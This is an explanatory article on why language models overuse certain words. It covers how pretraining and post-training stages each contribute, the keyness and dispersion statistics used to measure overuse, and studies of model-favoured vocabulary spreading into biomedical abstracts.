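# Separating pretraining frequency from post-training pressure in language model word choice

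## What an overused word is and which training stages could cause it

Large language models use some words and phrases, such as "delve", "underscore", "intricate" and "a testament to", far more often than people do. Researchers call this lexical overrepresentation. Its origin is hard to establish because developers train a model in several stages, and each stage can raise or lower a word's frequency.

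ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" about 570 times as often as human writers in an experiment with abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, sampled 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020. They had the model summarize each abstract in a couple of sentences and then write a new one of about 200 words from the summary. "Delves" appeared at a rate of 183 occurrences per million words (opm) in the 9,953 abstracts it returned, compared with an average of 0.32 opm in PubMed. The word has since become more common in published abstracts.

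### From next-token probabilities to a habit

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. A model's preference for "delves" therefore consists of raised probabilities at the many points where the word could come next, such as after "This study". Suppose the probability there rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. A reader of one abstract would hardly notice, but across 10,000 abstracts that open with "This study", the expected number that continue with "delves" rises from 10 to 500.

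Training sets these probabilities. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a training process in which every step is public. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, a stage called midtraining, and finally on long documents.

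The result is a base model, which continues a text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares a base model with an assistant on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to gambling legislation and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built from the same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

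Post-training covers everything that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example prompts with written answers and train the model to imitate the answers token by token. A word that is common in the answers becomes more probable in similar contexts. The answers can come from other models, so an older assistant's vocabulary can pass to a new one. Lambert reports that the roughly one million SFT examples behind Tülu 3 are mostly synthetic text from models such as GPT-4o.

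Preference optimization comes next in most training recipes. Raters, human or automated, compare answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred answers more likely than the rejected ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which scores an answer by predicting how much raters would like it. The language model then generates answers, and training shifts its probabilities towards those with high scores, while a penalty on distance from the starting model limits the shift. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Preference methods work on whole responses, whereas SFT supplies a target for each token. A word like "delve" may therefore become more frequent because it appears more often in the answers raters prefer, even if no rater likes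 the word itself.

Many pipelines add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. The program doesn't check style, but the training may still change it. The order of stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and then verifiable rewards for OLMo 2, but SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and then a final alignment stage for the Swiss model Apertus 1.5.

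### Overused compared with what

A rate of 183 opm means little without another rate to compare it with. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, point out that technical terms often need repetition, and they ask for a baseline of text with a similar purpose and audience. For example, ChatGPT-3.5 used "boasts" at 5.4 opm in the abstracts that Juzek and Ward generated, which is more than thirty times the PubMed rate of 0.16 but well under half the rate of 14.1 in a collection made up mostly of news. Which words count as overused also depends on genre. *Antislop* (2025) ranked the words that 67 models overuse relative to a human baseline. "Flickered" was among the top 120 for 98.5% of the models, and "muttered", "gaze" and "grinned" were for nearly as many. These words are typical of fiction, and hardly any of them would turn up in a study of abstracts.

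The baseline that matches readers' complaints is human text of the same genre, written before ChatGPT's release. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over 10,000 English webpages from July 2026 and found signs of AI authorship in 10% of them, and in over a third of those published since the release. Among pages from after the release, a set of words typical of AI rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026. Removing machine-written pages would not fully restore the baseline, because people's own word choice has changed too. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found an abrupt increase in ChatGPT's favoured words in unscripted podcast speech. Comparing any model with human text from 2026 would therefore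 make its word choice look more ordinary than it is.

The pretraining corpus is a different baseline because it is not a neutral sample of human writing. Developers choose the mix of genres, discard some documents and repeat others. The Olmo 3 team, for example, repeated text it rated as high quality and deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining. A model could use "intricate" exactly as often as it appears in its pretraining corpus and still use it more often than people do when writing abstracts.

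Judging the effect of post-training requires the base model's output as a baseline. Without it, comparing assistants with people shows that assistants overuse a word, but not what causes the overuse. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study of the "not X but Y" construction, acknowledges this limit in its measurements, which compare human text only with the output of instruction-tuned models.

The base-model and human baselines can agree closely on which words are overused. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, found 814 words that the post-trained version of Llama 3.2 3B used significantly more than its base version, and 813 of them were also significantly more frequent in its output than in human abstracts. However, this list leaves out any word that both versions overuse equally relative to human writing, which is the kind of word a pretraining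 explanation predicts.

The model version matters as much as the baseline. When Juzek and Ward repeated their test with GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 opm, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Habits have kept changing in later models. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, compared articles by people and by models on the same topics. Of the marked habits it found in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, only 45% appeared in both.

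### Splitting the overuse by stage

With a rate for each baseline and each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in its training), the overuse of a word splits into a sum:

log₂(final rate / human rate) = log₂(corpus / human) + log₂(base / corpus) + log₂(SFT / base) + log₂(preference-tuned / SFT)

The final model here is the preference-tuned one; a pipeline that then trains on verifiable rewards has one more term. The sum is an identity because each intermediate rate appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator, and so cancels. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so a term of +1 means the rate doubled and −1 means it halved. For "delves" in ChatGPT-3.5, the left side is about nine doublings. Outsiders cannot divide those nine among the stages because OpenAI has not released the training data or the checkpoints.

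An invented example shows the arithmetic. None of these rates comes from a real model.

| Text | Rate (opm) | Term | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 2 | | |
| Abstracts in the pretraining corpus | 4 | corpus / human | +1 |
| Base model | 2 | base / corpus | −1 |
| After SFT | 16 | SFT / base | +3 |
| After preference optimization | 64 | preference-tuned / SFT | +2 |

The final rate is 32 times the human rate, or five doublings, and the four terms add up to five. SFT accounts for the largest share of the doublings, but preference optimization added more occurrences, 48 opm compared with 14 for SFT. Doublings measure how strongly a stage changed the word's rate relative to its rate before that stage, while plain differences measure how many extra occurrences readers saw. The logarithmic scale works poorly for very rare words, because a rate of zero has no logarithm and a rate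 based on one or two occurrences gives an unstable term.

The cancellation also requires that each intermediate rate be the same measurement in both places. If one team measures a base model on news stories and another measures the SFT model on abstracts, their quotient mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the difference between news and abstracts. All the models therefore need the same prompts, and the human and corpus rates need to come from the genre those prompts call for. Using the same prompts is difficult with base models because they do not reliably follow requests. Juzek and Ward (2025) avoided this problem by giving both Llama versions the first half of real abstracts to continue and using the original second halves as the human baseline. Some differences remain even with matched prompts. *The One-Word Census* (2026) observes of its short-answer tests that part of the step from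 base model to SFT is learning to answer at all.

Even a clean set of terms does not show what each stage would have done alone. RLHF scores the model's own answers, so a word the SFT model never produces gets no reward, even if raters would have liked it. The preference data may also depend on the earlier stages. For Tülu 3, the developers used about a million preference pairs built on-policy, meaning with answers from the model in training. A term of +2 for preference optimization therefore describes the effect of that training on that particular SFT model. With different SFT examples, the term could have been +4 or 0.

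The same caution applies one stage earlier. In *The One-Word Census*, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B already ranked highly the answers that most models converge on, and SFT then concentrated probability on the most common of them. The sum would attribute the choice to SFT even though pretraining had helped produce it. Branching pipelines partly address this problem because they let researchers study reinforcement learning from more than one starting point. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes six models in the Olmo 3 family that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

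### Candidate explanations and who can test them

Juzek and Ward (2024) give six specific explanations for overuse, plus a catch-all category for other settings, and stress that several may hold at once. Most of these explanations correspond to a term in the sum.

| Explanation | Where it would appear | Test open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training data: the words are common in the corpus | corpus / human | Counting, where the corpus is public |
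| Fine-tuning data: the words are common in the example answers | SFT / base | Counting, or retraining on altered examples |
| Architecture: the network's design favours some words | base / corpus | Indirect, through models that share a design |
| Algorithms, such as the method of cutting text into tokens | mainly base / corpus | Partial; few models exist in suitable variants |
| Genre priming: a request for scientific prose triggers the words | any term, depending on the prompt | Direct, by changing the prompt |
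| Human feedback: raters favour answers with the words | preference-tuned / SFT | Recruited raters, public preference data |

Genre priming is the easiest to test but explains the least, because a positive result does not show why the model associates "delve" with science. At least on models they run themselves, outsiders can also vary sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often the software picks less probable tokens.

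In 2024, researchers largely could not test the data explanations. Juzek and Ward did not know the training corpus, so they used arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia, the news collection and PubMed itself as stand-ins. They concluded that their 21 marked words were probably not overrepresented in the training data. Their counts support this for most of the words, but "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" are more frequent in arXiv abstracts than in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts, and "boasts" is more frequent in news. Researchers also cannot tell from stand-ins how heavily a developer weighted each source. They can examine Olmo 3's training data directly, because Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage along with the checkpoints.

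To examine the role of architecture, Juzek and Ward compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which share a design. They computed per-word entropy, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. From base to chat, it fell from 1.616 to 1.051 on human abstracts and from 1.633 to 0.886 on ChatGPT's. Since the design was the same, something in post-training must have caused the larger fall on ChatGPT's abstracts. But the measure covers whole texts, so it does not show which words contributed to the fall. The chat version had also gone through both fine-tuning and RLHF, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. It also does not rule out an effect of architecture that both versions share.

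Human feedback is harder to examine because companies disclose little about their raters or the raters' choices. Researchers can recruit other people as raters, but they cannot ethically reproduce the time pressure and low pay that many raters work under.

Open models make most of these tests possible, but they may not have the habit being studied. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin counterpart of "not X but Y" in the answers of 12 open checkpoints with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their rates ranged from 0 to 1.41 per 10,000 characters, and ten of the twelve were below 0.5. The human rate was 0.94, and commercial models given the same prompts ranged from 2.38 to 8.68.

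## Measuring overuse with keyness and dispersion

Every term in the sum of doublings compares a word's rate in one body of text with its rate in another. Corpus linguists call the size of such a difference keyness: how much more frequent a word is in a target corpus than in a reference corpus. They have proposed dozens of formulas for it, and two formulas can put quite different words at the top of a list made from the same counts. Most of the formulas start from four numbers:

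| | Target corpus | Reference corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the word | a | b |
| All other words | c | d |

The target corpus has n₁ = a + c words, the reference corpus has n₂ = b + d words, and N = n₁ + n₂.

Two words from Juzek and Ward's comparison of the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B illustrate the formulas. In continuations of the same PubMed abstracts, the post-trained version used the verb "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, and the base version used it 4.3 times. For the noun "radar", the rates were 16.4 and 0.6. The two corpora contained 2.2 and 2.3 million words. Rounding both to 2 million for simplicity gives about 250 and 9 uses of "underscore", and about 33 and 1 of "radar".

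### Ratios and percentages

Juzek and Ward ranked words by percentage increase:

increase = 100 × (rate₁ − rate₂) / rate₂

It comes to 2,829% for "underscore" and 2,591% for "radar". The log ratio, log₂(rate₁ / rate₂), gives the same comparison as a number of doublings, about 4.9 and 4.8. Both formulas depend only on the ratio of the two rates, so they always rank words in the same order, as Sönning (2023) notes in *Evaluation of keyness metrics*, a survey and test of 32 measures. Studies of excess vocabulary in academic writing also use ratios, but they compare the observed rate with one projected from earlier years.

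A ratio doesn't reflect how many uses it is based on. Thirty-three uses against one give the same log ratio as 33,000 against 1,000. So, like the terms in the sum of doublings, the ratio is unstable for rare words. If the base model had used "radar" twice, the increase would have been about 1,250%, and if it had never used the word, the formula would have divided by zero. This instability affects most of the words at the top of Juzek and Ward's ranking. Of the 19 words they print, 14 have a base rate of 0.6 opm, or about one use, so the order among those 14 depends only on how often the post-trained model used them.

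Kilgarriff (2009) observes in *Simple maths for keywords* that simple ratios produce a list of rarer words. One remedy is to add a constant to both rates before dividing. Adding 10 opm lowers the ratio for "underscore" from 29 to 9.4 and the ratio for "radar" from 27 to 2.5, so the two words no longer rank close together. But the analyst has to choose the constant, and adding only 0.1 opm leaves the ratios at 28 and 24.

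### Chi-square and log-likelihood

Significance tests measure how surprising the counts would be if the word had the same underlying rate in both corpora. Under that assumption, the expected count E in each cell of the table is the row total times the column total, divided by N. The chi-square statistic compares it with the observed count O:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The 259 uses of "underscore" give an expected count of 129.5 in each corpus and an X² of about 224. For "radar", X² is about 30. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, and values above 10.83 at the 0.1% level. Juzek and Ward used this test to select significant differences, which they then ranked by percentage.

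Chi-square assumes that counts are roughly normally distributed, which is a poor fit for rare words. Dunning (1993) reports in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* that words occurring less than once in 50,000 words make up about 20–30% of newswire text. In the paper's example, a word has an expected count of 0.1 in a 100-word text. The true probability of finding it at least once is 0.095, but the normal approximation gives 0.0022, which makes an ordinary event look about 40 times less likely than it is.

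Dunning proposed a likelihood ratio instead. Its numerator is the highest probability the observed counts can have if both corpora share one rate for the word. Its denominator is the highest probability they can have if each corpus has its own rate. The statistic G² is −2 times the natural logarithm of this ratio, and for the four-cell table it simplifies to

G² = 2 Σ O ln(O / E)

For the two example words, the cells for "all other words" add almost nothing, which leaves:

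- "underscore": 2 × [250 ln(250/129.5) + 9 ln(9/129.5)] ≈ 281
- "radar": 2 × [33 ln(33/17) + 1 ln(1/17)] ≈ 38

X² and G² usually lead to the same decision when the corpora are the same size, but they diverge when a small target corpus is compared with a large reference corpus. For example, a word that occurs five times in a 100-word target corpus and five times in a 10,000-word reference corpus has an X² of about 245 but a G² of about 33. G² can still be computed when the reference count is zero, because that cell contributes nothing to the sum.

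G² is weak as a measure of overuse because it combines the size of a difference with the amount of evidence for it. If both corpora grow tenfold and the rates stay the same, G² also grows tenfold. Very common words can therefore score high on tiny differences. Juzek and Ward mention that the post-trained model used "of" 2% more than the base model. If "of" makes up 4% of the text, that difference yields a G² of about 16.5. A word that one model used five times and the other never used would get only 6.9.

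### Log-odds with a prior

In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) found problems with two ways of ranking words when they compared what Democrats and Republicans said about abortion in the US Senate. Ranking by difference in proportions put "to" and "the" at the top of the two parties' lists. Ranking by odds ratio favored obscure words. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for variants of "baby".

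Their solution has two parts. It first adds imaginary uses of each word to both corpora, which pulls extreme ratios towards 1, and then divides the resulting difference by its standard error:

δ = ln[(a + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − a − α)] − ln[(b + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − b − α)]

σ² ≈ 1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α)

z = δ / σ

Here α is the number of imaginary uses of the word and α₀ is the total number of imaginary words. Statisticians call these added counts a Dirichlet prior, after the probability distribution that justifies adding them. The prior is informative if it gives each word imaginary uses in proportion to its general frequency, so "the" gets many and "nuclear" gets few. Monroe and colleagues took these frequencies from Senate speeches on many topics.

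For the Llama example, suppose the prior adds 200,000 words to each corpus, a tenth of its size, with each word at its rate in the two corpora combined. That adds about 13 uses of "underscore" and 1.7 uses of "radar" to each corpus. The estimated ratio falls from about 28 to about 12 for "underscore" and from about 33 to about 13 for "radar". The z-scores are further apart, at 11.2 for "underscore" and 4.0 for "radar", because "radar" is so rare in the base corpus that its ratio is uncertain.

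The table adds an invented word with five uses in the target corpus and none in the reference corpus. The first two rows use Juzek and Ward's published figures, and the others use the rounded counts.

| Measure | "underscore" (250 v. 9) | "radar" (33 v. 1) | Invented word (5 v. 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage increase | 2,829% | 2,591% | undefined |
| Log ratio | 4.9 | 4.8 | infinite |
| X² | 224 | 30 | 5.0 |
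| G² | 281 | 38 | 6.9 |
| z with prior | 11.2 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The prior works best for the invented word. Both significance tests find the word significant at the 5% level, but its z-score with the prior is below the usual cutoff of 1.96. "Radar" is significant on all of these measures.

### Why "radar" is on the list

Juzek and Ward found that several abstracts in their sample were about radar. The post-trained model used the word "radar" in its continuations, and the base model didn't. "Theanine", an amino acid found in tea, and "interoceptive" are on the same list, probably for a similar reason.

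Juzek and Ward treat "radar" as a likely artefact of corpus size and expect a larger sample to help. A larger sample would make the percentages more stable, since the base count would no longer be a single use, but "radar" might still appear overused. If post-training made the model better at staying on topic, the post-trained version would use more of the prompt's vocabulary at any sample size, and G² would grow with the sample. The models would then really differ, but the difference would not be a preference for the word "radar".

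A stricter significance threshold doesn't solve the problem either. McEnery and Hardie (2012) note that keyword extraction typically involves many thousands of significance tests. With 20,000 different words and a 5% threshold, about 1,000 would pass by chance even if the two models used every word at the same underlying rate. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here raises the required G² from 3.84 to about 22, but "radar" still passes with a G² of 38.

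These tests wrongly treat a corpus as a bag of words, with each word drawn independently of the rest. Real texts have topics, so an abstract that uses "radar" once is likely to use it again. If the 33 uses came from four abstracts, they would be closer to four pieces of evidence than to 33.

Sönning illustrates the effect with an invented word in two corpora of ten 2,000-word texts each. The word occurs 130 times in the target corpus and 22 times in the reference corpus, but the counts per text range from 0 to 36 in the target corpus and from 0 to 10 in the reference corpus. G² gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks the 20 texts by how often they use the word and compares the ranks between corpora, gives a p-value of 0.022. The difference may well be real, but G² overstates the evidence for it by treating the 40,000 words as independent when they come from only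 20 texts.

### Measuring how widely a word is spread

Dispersion measures describe how evenly a word is spread across the texts in a corpus. The simplest is document frequency, the number or share of texts that contain the word. It would immediately show if "radar" appeared in only four of some 10,000 continuations.

Two more elaborate measures use the number of occurrences in each text as well. Juilland's D starts from the word's rate in each of n texts:

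D = 1 − CV / √(n − 1)

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of those rates divided by their mean. D is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if all uses fall in one of n equal texts. Gries's DP, short for deviation of proportions, runs in the opposite direction. As Gries (2021) defines it in *A new approach to (key) keywords analysis*,

DP = ½ Σ |s − v|

where s is a text's share of all the words in the corpus and v is its share of the uses of the word in question. If every text has exactly the share of uses that its length predicts, DP is 0. The more the uses pile up in a small part of the corpus, the closer it gets to 1.

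Collections of model output usually consist of thousands of short texts, and DP's formula gives it a limitation on such collections. If a collection has n texts of equal length and a word's uses are spread evenly over k of them, then s = 1/n for every text, and v = 1/k for the k texts that contain the word and 0 for the others.

- The k texts with the word contribute k × (1/k − 1/n) = 1 − k/n.
- The n − k texts without it contribute (n − k) × 1/n = 1 − k/n.

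DP is half of this sum, so DP = 1 − k/n. A word used 250 times can appear in at most 250 texts, so in a corpus of 10,000 texts of equal length its DP is at least 0.975, however evenly a model uses it. The next table applies both formulas to such a corpus.

| Texts containing the word (of 10,000) | DP | Juilland's D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9996 | 0.50 |
| 33 | 0.9967 | 0.83 |
| 230 | 0.9770 | 0.93 |
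| 5,000 | 0.5000 | 0.99 |

DP is close to 1 for every rare word. D, by contrast, can make a rare word look widely spread, giving 0.83 to a word found in only 33 of 10,000 texts. In *On the (non)utility of Juilland's D to measure lexical dispersion*, Biber, Reppen and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with the British National Corpus. When they divided the corpus into many parts, even words with highly skewed distributions had D values that suggested a relatively uniform spread. They found DP more reliable. Preferring DP makes sense for words that appear in a good share of the parts, but "underscore" and "radar" are far too rare for that. Document frequency separates such words better, because the difference between 4 texts and 230 is clear.

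### Keyness from documents instead of words

In *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses*, Egbert and Biber base a keyness measure on document frequency. They object that standard keyness does not consider the individual texts in a corpus, so the keywords it produces are often not widely dispersed or truly representative. Their text-dispersion keyness keeps the G² formula but fills the table with counts of texts, where a and b are the numbers of texts that contain the word and c and d are the numbers that do not.

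Suppose that "radar" appears in 4 of 10,000 continuations by the post-trained model and in 1 of 10,000 by the base model. The expected count is 2.5 in each corpus, and counting continuations instead of occurrences lowers G² from 38 to 1.9, which is far from significant. If "underscore" appears in 230 continuations against 9, its G² is about 257, almost as high as before. These document counts are assumptions, since Juzek and Ward's table gives only word rates, but a word will stay significant only if the model uses it in many abstracts rather than a few.

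Gries welcomes the use of dispersion but thinks that Egbert and Biber discard too much information. Their measure records only whether a word appears in each text, so it ignores the text's length and how many times the word is used in it. Gries gives the example of an invented 31,000-word corpus in ten parts, where a word is used six times. The measure gives the same result whether the word appears twice in each of the three largest parts or four times, once and once in three small parts, although DP is 0.52 in the first case and above 0.8 in the second.

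Egbert and Biber justified leaving frequency out partly by arguing that a word found in many texts must also be at least moderately frequent. Gries tests how closely frequency and dispersion are correlated in the spoken part of the British National Corpus. Over the whole vocabulary, frequency predicts the dispersion measure DP very well, with an R² of 0.92. Among words with between 2,036 and 5,838 occurrences, which include "council" and "nothing", the R² is only 0.09. The correlation is therefore weak among fairly frequent content words, which are usually the ones a keyword analysis is meant to find. Gries recommends keeping frequency, keyness and dispersion as separate values rather than merging them into one score.

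The first objection matters much less for abstracts of a hundred or two hundred words. Few of them contain "underscore" more than once, so the number of abstracts containing the word is nearly the same as its total count. In longer texts the two numbers can differ more, because document frequency treats a story in which a model writes "flickered" nine times the same as one in which it writes it once. Reporting the rate, the ratio and the document frequency together covers both short and long texts.

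### Lemmas, parts of speech and comparable texts

The counts also depend on what the analyst treats as one word. Juzek and Ward reduced each word to its lemma, or dictionary form, so that "delve" and "delves" count together. They also used a tagger to mark each word's part of speech, so that "run" the verb and "run" the noun count separately. Counting lemmas keeps a change in a word's form from looking like a change in how often the word is used. If a newer model writes "delving" where an older one wrote "delves", the count of "delves" falls but the lemma count stays the same.

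Automatic tagging introduces errors, and several appear in Juzek and Ward's list. It contains "vocabulary" as an adjective, "behavioral" as a noun and a verb "multifacete", which must come from "multifaceted". The adjective "nuanced" is at the top with 51.4 opm, directly above a verb "nuance" with 39 opm. Scientific abstracts rarely use "nuance" as a verb, so most of those uses are probably the adjective "nuanced" with the wrong tag. Merging the two entries would give about 90 opm against 1.2. The split matters little here because both entries are highly significant, but splitting a rarer word could push each entry below the threshold.

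Text length affects document frequency more than it affects the other measures. A word with a constant rate of 125 opm has a 1.2% chance of appearing in a 100-word text and an 11.8% chance of appearing in a 1,000-word text. A model that writes longer answers will therefore seem to spread all its words more widely. Researchers can cut the texts to equal length or compare only answers of similar length.

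Matching topics is harder. As "radar" shows, one model can stay closer to the prompt than the other even when both get the same prompts. Two further checks are easy when the prompts match. The first is to leave out any use of a word that already occurs in the prompt, which would remove most topic words. The second is to count the prompts for which only the post-trained model used the word and those for which only the base model did. A preference for "underscore" should appear across many unrelated prompts.

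### How well the measures perform

Researchers have compared keyness measures mainly on human text, where the most common one, the likelihood-ratio test, does rather badly. About 80% of the 47 keyword studies that Sönning surveyed used it to rank words. Paquot and Bestgen had already compared it with the t-test and the Wilcoxon test, and objected that it uses absolute frequencies and so cannot account for variation within a corpus.

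Sönning tested how well each of the 32 measures identifies verbs typical of academic writing. The test used research articles and fiction from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, about 140 million words of each. Sönning divided these into 100 subsets of roughly 520 texts, balanced between the two genres, and used every measure to rank the same 700 verbs in each subset. The answer key was the 223 verbs from an existing list of academic vocabulary that were frequent enough to include. Coverage is the share of those 223 verbs that appear in a measure's top 223. Reliability is the agreement between a measure's rankings across the 100 subsets, with a maximum of 1.

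| Measure | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio test (G²) | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Wilcoxon rank-sum test | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Difference in document frequency | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The difference in the share of texts containing a verb did as well as the best statistical test and considerably better than text-dispersion keyness, although both use the same information. Sönning suggests that recording only whether each text contains a word makes a ranking robust against small disturbances in the data. Egbert and Biber's evaluation on a corpus of online registers also supports counting texts. According to Gries, text-dispersion keyness outperformed four other methods there. Two of those four combined word frequency with a minimum number of texts and did quite poorly, which suggests that a simple cutoff does not work as well as building dispersion into the measure.

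These results may not carry over to language models. The answer key is based on both frequency and dispersion, which Sönning acknowledges may favour measures that mix the two. That would help explain why differences did better than ratios in the test, since a difference in rates tends to be larger for common words. A list of academic verbs for teaching should contain common words, but a rare word that a model uses fifty times too often may matter just as much in a study of model habits.

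The texts were also long, about 5,000 words on average, and Sönning notes that shorter texts still need to be tested. The Wilcoxon test would probably lose some of its advantage on them. In a collection of abstracts, nearly every text has zero uses of "underscore", so nearly all the ranks are tied. With the word in 230 of 10,000 texts by the post-trained model and 9 by the base model, a random post-trained text would outrank a random base text with a probability of only 0.51, counting ties as half. The difference would still be significant, but the test would use little information beyond document frequency.

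### Ranking overused words in fiction

*Antislop*, the study of 67 models' overused words, applies the simplest of these measures on the largest scale. Its measure of over-representation is a plain ratio,

ρ = frequency in the model's output / frequency in human text

calculated for single words and for sequences of two and three words. For single words, the human frequencies come from wordfreq, a software library of general word frequencies. For sequences they come from creative writing on Reddit and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. The analysis drops function words before it forms sequences, so the trigram "voice barely whisper" stands for phrases such as "voice barely above a whisper".

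In 2,000 stories by Google's gemma-3-12b, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text, "unsettlingly" 3,833 times and "shimmered" 2,882 times. Among trigrams, "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent and "voice trembling slightly" 731 times. The ratio for "Elara" is so high largely because people rarely write the name. Comparing stories with general text also inflates other single-word ratios, since a word like "shimmered" is more common in fiction, whoever writes it. The trigram ratios are easier to interpret because most of their baseline is literary text.

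To compare models, the study builds a profile of each one from its top 120 over-represented words and top 40 over-represented two-word and three-word sequences. An item must occur in answers to at least three different prompts, a low minimum document frequency that excludes items such as a character's name that appears in only one story. The study then counts how many of the 67 models have each item in their profile.

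| Word | Models | Trigram | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| flickered | 98.5% | voice barely whisper | 68.7% |
| flicker | 94.0% | said voice low | 61.2% |
| flickering | 92.5% | air thick scent | 49.3% |
| leaned | 82.1% | took deep breath | 44.8% |
| muttered | 82.1% | smile playing lips | 43.3% |

The first three words are forms of one lemma, so a lemmatized list would have shown one habit instead of three. A little further down, "containment" (77.6%) and "addendum" (74.6%) seem out of place among "grinned" and "murmured". Like "radar", they may come from only a few texts, since a few prompts that call for reports from a secret facility would be enough to get them past the three-prompt rule. The share of models is also a kind of document frequency, with models in place of texts, and it has a similar weakness. The profiles cluster by model family, so the share can count one inherited habit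 several times across related models. Individual models can also be extreme. Mistral-small-3.1 produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts.

Names pose a special problem for any count of words, since a story that mentions its heroine forty times has still made only one choice of name. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, therefore count characters and not mentions. If a collection has N named characters and cᵢ of them have name i, their measure is

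SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

which is the probability that two characters picked at random share a name. It needs neither a human baseline nor a list of suspect names. If 27 of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 73 all have different names, SR is 7.1%. That is close to the average of 7.3% that Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured for 20 models without any countermeasures. When they banned the names a model was known to overuse, it settled on new favourites. A count of the banned names alone would have recorded a success, whereas SR also picked up the replacements.

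## The surge of model-favoured words in academic writing

Keyness can also compare the same kind of text at two dates. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If researchers then used it to draft or edit their papers, the words it overuses should have become more common in print. They did in biomedical abstracts, where vocabulary changed more than it had after the outbreak of COVID-19.

### Excess vocabulary

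*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from epidemiology, where excess mortality is the number of deaths above what earlier years predict. Excess vocabulary consists of words that appear more often in a given year than their earlier trend predicts.

The team took 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, published between 2010 and 2024. For each word and year, they calculated the document frequency as a share of all abstracts:

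p = (a + 1) / (b + 1)

Here a is the number of abstracts that contain the word and b is the total number of abstracts that year. Adding 1 to each prevents a division by zero later.

They then projected each word's share for 2024 from its shares in 2021 and 2022:

q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

This continues the change between those two years for two more years. If the share fell from 2021 to 2022, the projection simply stays at the 2022 level, which keeps the estimated excess low. The team left 2023 out of the projection because ChatGPT could already have affected it. The last step compares the observed share with the projected one in two ways:

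- excess gap: δ = p − q
- excess ratio: r = p / q

Suppose "underscores" appeared in 0.05% of abstracts in 2021 and 0.06% in 2022. The projection for 2024 is 0.06 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.08%. If the word actually appeared in 1.10% of abstracts, the gap is 1.02 percentage points and the ratio is about 13.8. The yearly shares are invented, but 13.8 is the ratio that Kobak and colleagues found for this word. In a year with 1.5 million abstracts, 16,500 would contain "underscores" instead of the projected 1,200.

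The highest ratios belonged to rare words, such as "delves" (28.0) and "showcasing" (10.7). The largest gaps belonged to common words that few readers would find suspicious, such as "potential" (5.2 percentage points), "findings" (4.1) and "crucial" (3.7).

A word can also become more common because the world has changed. The ratio was 9.9 for "ebola" in 2015 and 40.4 for "zika" in 2017. Kobak and colleagues therefore sorted all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 by hand into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "notably", without seeing the year when each word surged. Nearly all of the 190 excess words in 2021 were content words, while nearly all of the 454 in 2024 were style words, two thirds of them verbs. A new disease can explain a rise in "remdesivir", but no research topic explains a simultaneous rise in "notably" across hundreds of journals.

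### Why 13.5% is a minimum

Each gap sets a minimum for the share of abstracts that a model helped write. In 2024, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected. If models account for the whole difference, they helped write at least 5.2% of abstracts, since each abstract is counted only once. The true share is higher if models also helped write abstracts that don't contain "potential" or would have contained it anyway.

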